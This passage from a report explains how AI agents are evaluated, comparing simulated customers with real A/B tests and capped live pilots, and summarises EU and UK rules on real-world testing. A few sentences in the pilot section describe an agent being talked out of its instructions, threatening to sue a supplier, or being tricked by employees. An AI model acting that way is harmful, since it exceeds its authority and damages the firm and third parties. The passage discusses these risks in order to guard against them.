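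Agents with similar success rates are the hardest to rank. Bodhwani and colleagues compared 25 customer-service agents using simulated customers and a language-model judge. The judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with that of an automatic check. The judge picked the worse of two agents less than 1% of the time when their success rates were at least 10 points apart, but 31% of the time (95% interval 12% to 50%) when they were closer. More than half of the pairs among the better agents were that close. The judge and the check scored the same simulated conversations, so the 0.94 doesn't show that either would rank agents as live customers would.

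Yu and colleagues ran four trading methods with real money, and the results followed a similar pattern. Paper trading over the same four weeks correctly identified the best and worst methods by return but reversed the middle two, which were less than a point apart.

### Simulated and real A/B tests

*SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of comparisons, from 50 online shops on Shopify's platform that had already run an A/B test of a new design on real visitors. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and measures which does better. For each shop, 600 simulated shoppers browsed the two versions, with profiles drawn from records of the shop's own visitors. In 77% of shops (95% interval 66% to 87%), the simulation correctly predicted whether the new design would raise or lower the share of visitors who put something in their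 basket. The predicted and real sizes of the change had a correlation of 0.55. Accuracy fell to 44%, no better than guessing, when the simulated shoppers had no profiles and were told only what to look for and how to decide.

*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) simulated 40 past tests of page designs at Amazon. When each simulated customer rated both versions side by side, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 75% of tests that measured clicks and 80% of those that measured subscriptions. When simulated customers rated each version separately, accuracy fell to 40% and 45%. Real visitors see only one version, so the less realistic format predicted better. The study also excluded more than half of the original set of tests because their real results were unclear, which a firm can't do for a design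 it hasn't tested yet.

An accuracy of 77% is useful for screening ideas but too low for a final decision. Suppose one new design in five helps, the rest do harm, and the simulation correctly classifies 77% of each group. Only about 46% of the designs it recommends would then help. That is much better than the 20% the firm would get by picking at random, but more than half of the recommended designs would still do harm.

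Simulated effects can also be the wrong size. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify used data from real tests by the website Upworthy and found that simulated responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people. They closed this gap by using human results to learn how simulated responses translate into real ones.

This calibration relies on two assumptions. The first is that which version a person saw doesn't help predict their actual response once the simulated response and the person's characteristics are known. The second is that simulated and human responses are related in the same way in the new test as in the calibration data. A firm can partly check both assumptions on past tests, but it can't confirm them for a new kind of change without new human results. Persson and colleagues note that simulation promises the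 greatest benefit for these new kinds of change.

A simulator can rank two versions of an agent in the wrong order if its errors favour one of them. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with 2,790 real sales conversations whose outcomes are known. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. A pushy sales agent could therefore lose many real customers at this point but few simulated ones, and rank above a patient agent that sells more in practice. Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates with simulated customers were too low on the hardest tasks and too high on moderate ones, so simulation could also reverse the ranking of two agents that are good at different tasks.

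### A live pilot with capped stakes

A live pilot provides the real results that these corrections need. With ten refund claims of under £200 each, the firm risks less than £2,000. The payment software should enforce the cap, because the agent could misread an instruction in its prompt or a supplier could talk it out of following one. The firm also needs to limit harm beyond the refund amount, such as the agent threatening to sue a supplier the firm depends on. If the firm allows only a few open claims at a time, staff can stop the agent after its first serious mistake, before it repeats the mistake in 50 other conversations.

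Ten claims are enough to expose a fault that affects most of them, but not to show that the agent is reliable. If none of the ten goes seriously wrong, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 26%. After 100 claims with no serious failures, the limit is about 3%, which for a firm with 10,000 claims a year would allow up to about 300 failures. Comparing the agent with employees takes even more claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 64% and 74%, the firm would need to randomly assign about 330 claims to the agent and another 330 to its employees.

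The caps also change what the pilot measures. A supplier might pay £150 to end a tedious correspondence but send a £15,000 claim to its lawyers. Small trades barely move the market price. Few people will spend an afternoon trying to trick an agent that can give away only £5. A two-week pilot may also end before anyone discovers a trick and shares it, as employees did with the shop in Anthropic's office.

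As with Andon Labs' vending machines, human approval of payments can make a pilot look safer than unsupervised use would be. To estimate how the agent would do alone, the firm should count as a failure every bad payment an employee stops. Some results also arrive late, since a supplier may agree to a refund and never pay it, or quietly raise its prices on the next order.

Raising the limits in stages deals with some of these problems. The firm could move from £200 claims to £2,000 claims while keeping the number of claims and the amount of supervision the same. If success then falls, the larger sums are the likely cause. The firm can also rebuild each new set of real claims in the simulator to see whether the old correction still holds. If it replaces the underlying model, the earlier results are for a different agent, and the firm should lower the limits again until it has new results.

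### Real-world testing under EU and UK rules

The European Union's AI Act treats testing in real-world conditions separately from testing in a laboratory or simulation. Article 60 lets developers test certain high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market, including systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The national market surveillance authority must approve the developer's test plan, though in most countries 30 days without an answer counts as approval. The test can last six months and can be extended once for another six.

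The developer must also register the test, have qualified people oversee it, and obtain informed consent from the participants, with an exception for some law-enforcement tests. Participants can withdraw at any time. It must be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides, which limits harm in a similar way to a cap on spending. This condition is easier to meet for a credit score, which an employee can override, than for a negotiation, where the other side may hold the firm to a concession. Asking for consent could also affect the results, because people who know they are in a test may behave differently from ordinary customers.

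Article 60 sets no minimum simulation score for a system to reach before it interacts with real people. Once the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, developers must also test those systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance before putting them on the market. An agent that only recovers refunds from suppliers would not normally count as high-risk, so under these rules a firm could put it straight into use.

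In 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, started AI Live Testing, a voluntary scheme for firms with an AI system that is ready for use in UK financial markets. The first group included NatWest and Monzo. Firms that are still experimenting can use a separate FCA programme, the Supercharged Sandbox, which offers computing power and data. The FCA created the live scheme partly because firms were getting stuck between a successful trial version and real use. The scheme covers the whole system, including the model, the firm's governance, human oversight and checks on outputs. Taking part doesn't amount to regulatory approval, and the firm remains responsible for how the system treats customers.
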